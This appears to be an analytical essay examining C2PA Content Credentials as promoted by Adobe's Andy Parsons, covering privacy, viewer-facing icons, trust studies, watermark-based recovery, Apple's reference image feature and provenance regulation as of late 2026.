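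Parsons was less consistent about surveillance. Early in the interview he said that countermeasures were in place to prevent anyone from using the system for it. Later he conceded that someone could build behaviour tracking on top of the standard, and said the standard neither encourages nor precludes this. The later answer is accurate, because nobody can control everything that people build with an open standard.

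The choice also belongs to whoever controls the software, who may not be the person at risk. Adobe's *Content authenticity arrives for enterprises* advertises tools that can attach credentials automatically to a company's marketing material. This is voluntary for the company, but a designer who works there may have no say. The same would be true of a freelance photographer if the agencies that buy her pictures required credentials. At the Toronto meeting, Kaye, who shared a panel with Parsons, also raised the privacy of journalists' subjects and sources. A source who appears in a photograph has not agreed to a record of when and where someone took it.

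Parsons himself wants to limit the choice in some cases. He asked Congress to consider requiring credentials in campaign material, and he wants the public to become sceptical of important content that lacks them. The campaign rule is fairly easy to defend, since a campaign is a public organisation seeking votes, so its claim to anonymity is weak. The general scepticism is harder to reconcile with an opt-in system, because a war photographer who leaves her credentials off would lose credibility.

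Separating "how" from "who" gives her some protection. She could satisfy an editor or a law that required Content Credentials by signing with a conforming product and leaving out her name. This wouldn't work if the editor or law also required a CAWG identity assertion, and nothing in the standard prevents that.

The C2PA does not appear to use its trust list to protect users from products that force them to disclose personal information, although it could refuse those products certificates. The specification only "strongly" encourages products to give creators control over what they include. Separate C2PA guidance calls for the creator's consent, but the Conformance Program holds products to the specification, the certificate policy and the security requirements, so a camera that always recorded its owner's location could apparently still pass.

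## What viewers see, and what happens when the data is removed

Viewers depend on a website, app or browser to find the manifest, check it against a trust list and display the result. In the Senate statement, Parsons described three stages. An icon shows that more information exists, and clicking it opens a panel with a few important facts, such as the creator and whether generative AI was used. For the full history, the viewer takes the picture to the Verify site and compares it with the original. Adobe's *Chrome browser extension overview* describes the same stages, with a pin marked "Cr", then a quick summary, then a detailed inspection tool.

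The website or browser extension draws the icon after finding a manifest, so a site that ignores credentials shows no icon. Parsons wrote that the icon "accompanies the content", but it is not part of the picture. Anyone can paste the letters "Cr" into the corner of a fake, and people who don't click them won't find out that they do nothing. Digiday's *Adobe debuts new icon as a ‘nutrition label’ for generative AI content* nevertheless called the icon "tamper-proof" when Adobe launched it in October 2023.

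Parsons describes the icon as meaning only that there is more to read. A wholly AI-generated picture can carry it as properly as a news photograph can. His description is accurate, but it fits poorly with how he sells credentials to advertisers. Kumar (2026), in *As synthetic media goes viral, advertisers push for tamper-proof trust signals*, quoted him saying that "trust signals matter". A company that pays for a trust signal wants customers to feel reassured when they see it, whether or not they click on it.

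### The nutrition label

Parsons has compared Content Credentials to the nutrition label on food since at least the icon's launch, though for different purposes. In 2023 he used the comparison to argue for brevity, telling Digiday that a label "five miles long" would be transparent but not digestible, and that the project would fail if it did not work for consumers at the speed of social media. In PetaPixel's *Adobe Pushes Content Authenticity Forward With a Free Web App* (2024), he was addressing artists and also likened credentials to a painter's signature. In a February 2026 talk in India that Digital Watch transcribed, he said that nobody stops a shopper from buying unhealthy food, but the shopper has a right to know what is in it, and digital content needs the same foundation.

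The comparison with nutrition labels is a good guide to designing the panel. It is weaker as an argument about rights, because a 1990 law requires American food companies to print the labels, while Parsons presents credentials as opt-in. A right to know means little if the seller may leave the label off. A laboratory can also test food and find that its label is false, but nobody can reliably tell from a finished picture which edits its maker failed to record. Many social media platforms also remove the credentials before displaying a picture, whereas supermarkets sell food with its labels still on.

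### What labels do to viewers

Marianne Fjellhaug of Media Cluster Norway presented the largest test of the panel so far at the Toronto meeting in April 2026. In that study, *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, Trattner, Forstner and colleagues showed previews of news articles to 6,114 people in the United States, Britain and Norway. Each picture had either no label or one of three labels beneath it: the Content Credentials logo, the logo with details such as source and date, or a full panel that also described checks and edits. Participants then rated their trust in the news source on a seven-point scale.

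| Label | Change in trust, compared with no label |
|---|---|
| Logo only | +0.13 |
| Logo and source details | +0.29 |
| Full panel | +0.50 |

The average without a label was about 3.9, so even the full panel had only a modest effect. In the American sample, the logo alone did not raise trust. This matters because most people on a real site would see only the logo unless they clicked, whereas the experiment put the details directly under the picture.

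The study supports a claim about trust but provides little evidence about accuracy. All the pictures were stock or editorial images and none were AI-generated, so participants had no fakes to catch. Trust rose even though the researchers generated some details when real ones were unavailable and used placeholder text for the edits. It rose slightly more for sources with a poor reputation, such as The Sun, than for respected ones. The increase would be just as useful to a publisher that did not deserve the trust as to one that did.

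Parsons co-wrote an earlier study with less favorable results, *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023), which tested labels on social media. According to Trattner and colleagues, the study found that the labels helped people spot manipulative content but also lowered their trust in credible sources.

His warning about length has some support too. Project Reynir's *Reynir report fall 2025* (2025) describes a BBC test in which a high amount of detail added no more trust than a medium amount. In the larger study, more detail kept helping, but the fullest label was a single panel, much shorter than what he warned about.

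### How a lost record comes back

Viewers can see Content Credentials only if the manifest reaches them. Many platforms delete metadata when someone uploads a file, and a screenshot creates a new file without it. News organisations can lose credentials on their own websites because the delivery networks that resize their pictures often drop the data. Cloudflare, which runs such a network, now lets customers keep the credentials, and it signs the changes it makes to the pictures.

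For pictures that do lose their manifest, the C2PA standard supports soft bindings, which are watermarks or fingerprints that lead back to a stored copy. C2PA calls the combination of signed metadata, watermark and fingerprint "Durable Content Credentials". Suppose that the photographer's edited picture has all three:

1. On export, the editing program hides an identification number in the pixels as an invisible watermark. It also computes a fingerprint, a short code based on how the picture looks, and stores this online with a copy of the manifest.
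2. Someone takes a screenshot and posts it. The manifest is gone, but the watermark is still in the pixels.
3. A checking tool reads the number and fetches the stored manifest. If the watermark is unreadable, the tool can search for a similar fingerprint.
4. The tool computes the screenshot's fingerprint and compares it with the stored one.

The last step guards against a forger who copies the watermark from a genuine news photograph onto a fake. The number would lead to the genuine record, but the two pictures would have different fingerprints. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) acknowledges that people can sometimes fake or remove watermarks and that fingerprint matching is only probabilistic.

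The fingerprint is less useful for detecting small edits. It has to tolerate compression and cropping, so it may still match after someone replaces one face in the handshake photograph. The hard binding cannot show whether someone edited the scene, because a screenshot has different bytes from the original even when the scene is unchanged. A recovered record shows where a picture probably came from, but the viewer still has to compare the two versions by eye.

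In an October 2024 interview with Digital Photography Review, published as *Adobe Content Credentials check-in*, Parsons said that Adobe keeps only "1KB or so of cryptographically signed metadata", not the picture. He added that Adobe does not want to hold every credential. Getty Images could run its own store, for example, and someone else could use a blockchain.

One kilobyte is plausible for the credentials that Adobe's new web app was adding, which consisted mainly of a name and linked social media accounts. It is too small for useful thumbnails, and without an image of the original, the viewer has nothing to compare. With many stores, a checking tool must also know which one to search. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, still listed this as a research problem, with a central collection of stores as one option.

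Digital Photography Review tried the system on two pictures that its staff had edited with Photoshop's AI tools and posted to Instagram. Instagram labelled only one of them, although both had gone through the same steps. Adobe's browser extension found no credentials on the page. The staff then uploaded a screenshot to the checking site and pressed a button to search for possible matches, which brought up the full edit history. Viewers would only run this search if they already suspected that there was a history to find.

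Parsons told the senators that, thanks to recovery, "you can always go back to the source". "Always" is too strong, and his previous sentence had limited the claim to credentials stored in the cloud. Recovery needs a watermark or fingerprint that survives, a stored record, and a tool that looks for it. If a camera only embeds a manifest, the credentials can't be recovered once that manifest is removed. In October 2024 Adobe was still working on watermarks for video and audio, and Parsons would not give a date.

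A determined attacker can also remove the watermark. Young and colleagues cite methods that remove it almost perfectly with little loss of quality. They warn against offering public detectors without extra safeguards, since an attacker can keep altering a picture until the detector finds nothing. In an interview with Watson (2024), *Adobe's Andy Parsons discusses efforts to combat disinformation*, Parsons said that Adobe had made its watermark, TrustMark, open source and chosen not to patent it so that others would adopt it. That probably helps adoption, but it also lets an attacker run the detector on their own computer.

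### What a missing credential means

According to C2PA's guidance, when a tool finds no credentials, either the file did not come from a conforming tool or something stripped the data. Neither implies deception, but the guidance advises people to treat content with "missing or invalid" credentials cautiously. This puts an ordinary holiday photograph without credentials in the same group as a file that has failed a tampering check.

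The public scepticism that Parsons told the senators he hoped for goes further. Whether it would be justified depends on how much honest content carries credentials. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pictures of a news event are fake and no fake has a credential. If 5 per cent of the honest pictures have credentials, 855 honest pictures and all 100 fakes lack them, so a picture without a credential has a 10.5 per cent chance of being fake, compared with 10 per cent before anyone checked. If 95 per cent of the honest pictures have credentials, only 45 lack them, and the chance rises to 69 per cent.

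The numbers are invented, but late 2026 is much closer to the first case. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls a manifest "evidence of provenance when present and silent when absent", which is the right way to treat manifests for now. Young and colleagues worry that legitimate media without provenance will lose credibility, and want the industry to work on preventing this through displays and public education.

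Parsons's hope applied only to important content, and he joked to Digital Photography Review that nobody cares how secure a picture of his cat is. But bystanders with phones take many of the important pictures, and they don't know in advance which ones will matter. His more modest claims are easier to defend. He told Watson that the aim was to help honest people prove their work is authentic, and he told Digital Photography Review that credentials were no "silver bullet", because people share what suits their views even when they know it is fake.

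### The obstacles in late 2026

In his February 2026 talk, Parsons acknowledged that adoption was uneven, many social media platforms stripped metadata, few people knew the icon, the interfaces were at an early stage, and the business case had been "challenging". Most of this was still true at the end of the year.

Adoption has grown from a small base to 54 conforming products from 31 companies, by C2PA's count on 14 May 2026. More than 120 other companies were interested, and there was a queue to get in. Phones matter most for reaching ordinary photographers. In October 2024 Parsons said the camera industry was largely on board but one phone maker was "notably absent". He did not name it, but he probably meant Apple.

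Apple introduced a different system in September 2026. Apple (2026) explains in a technical post that the camera sensor in the iPhone 18 Pro can sign the pixels before the phone's software processes them. Apple's servers then turn this data into a viewable "reference image", which people can compare with the edited photograph to see what changed. Two time-stamps, one from before the shot and one from after, show when the photographer took the picture. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, adds that every reference image carries the same Apple signature, so the signature does not reveal whose phone took the picture.

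Apple criticises C2PA-based systems for attaching metadata only after capture, which leaves them open to compromise at any point in the chain of edits. The forged Nikon pictures show that the concern is reasonable. But a reference image does not record how someone made an edit or which tool they used, so it replaces only part of what a manifest does. Gregory, who works at WITNESS and helped write the C2PA's study of harms, notes that Apple does not specify in its paper whether its fraud checks catch a photograph of a screen.

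The feature will also take time to reach many people. According to MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026), it is opt-in and works only on the two Pro models, and nobody in the EU or China could capture reference images at launch. Other apps can display the images if their developers add support. Apple planned to support SynthID, Google's watermark for AI-generated pictures, later in the year.

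LinkedIn and YouTube display Content Credentials, and Meta uses them as one signal for its "AI info" label. But in October 2026 *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* still reported that "most upload paths" strip them. Browser support has come more slowly than Parsons expected. He told Digital Photography Review in 2024 that credentials belonged in browsers and operating systems, and he predicted a good deal of work on browsers within twelve months. Two years later, browsers were still adding support. In its guidance, C2PA told people to upload files to a checking website and said that most of the public would not yet know the standard. Parsons had noticed this unfamiliarity in India, where audience members squinted at the icon on his lapel pin.

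As for the business case, Parsons remarked in the talk that helping to preserve democracy is "maybe not a good way to make money". Klarna's marketing chief, David Sandstrom, had told Digiday in 2023 that the icon sounded useful between businesses but that he was not sure consumers cared. The Norwegian-led study gives publishers a commercial reason to show credentials. Parsons himself expects more from regulation, which he called a catalyst. Young and colleagues set out the main duties as they stood in January 2026:

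| Law | Who has to act | Duty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of generative AI | Mark output so that software can detect it as AI-made | August 2026 |
| California AI Transparency Act | Providers of generative AI | Put a hidden disclosure in output and offer a public checking tool | August 2026 |
| California AI Transparency Act | Large online platforms | Detect standard provenance data, keep it where feasible and show users what it reveals | January 2027 |
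| California AI Transparency Act | Makers of cameras and other recording devices | Let users include provenance data | January 2028 |
| India's draft IT rules of 2025 | AI tools and large social media platforms | Label synthetic content; platforms must also ask uploaders about it and check their answers | Proposed |

Parsons was speaking of India's "new IT rules" as a fact by the time of his talk in February.

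California's platform rule comes closest to what Parsons asked Congress for in 2023, a requirement that provenance stay with content wherever it goes. The rule had not yet taken effect in early December 2026. Young and colleagues fear that it could backfire because it covers any widely adopted standard, so platforms might display unsigned metadata that anyone can edit. California also wants disclosures in AI output to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", but they say this is not technically feasible.

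These laws make credentials on AI output more like food labels, since the maker no longer has a free choice. They do much less for real photographs. Even in 2028, California will only require new cameras to offer the option, so the share of real photographs with credentials will still depend on how many photographers turn it on.
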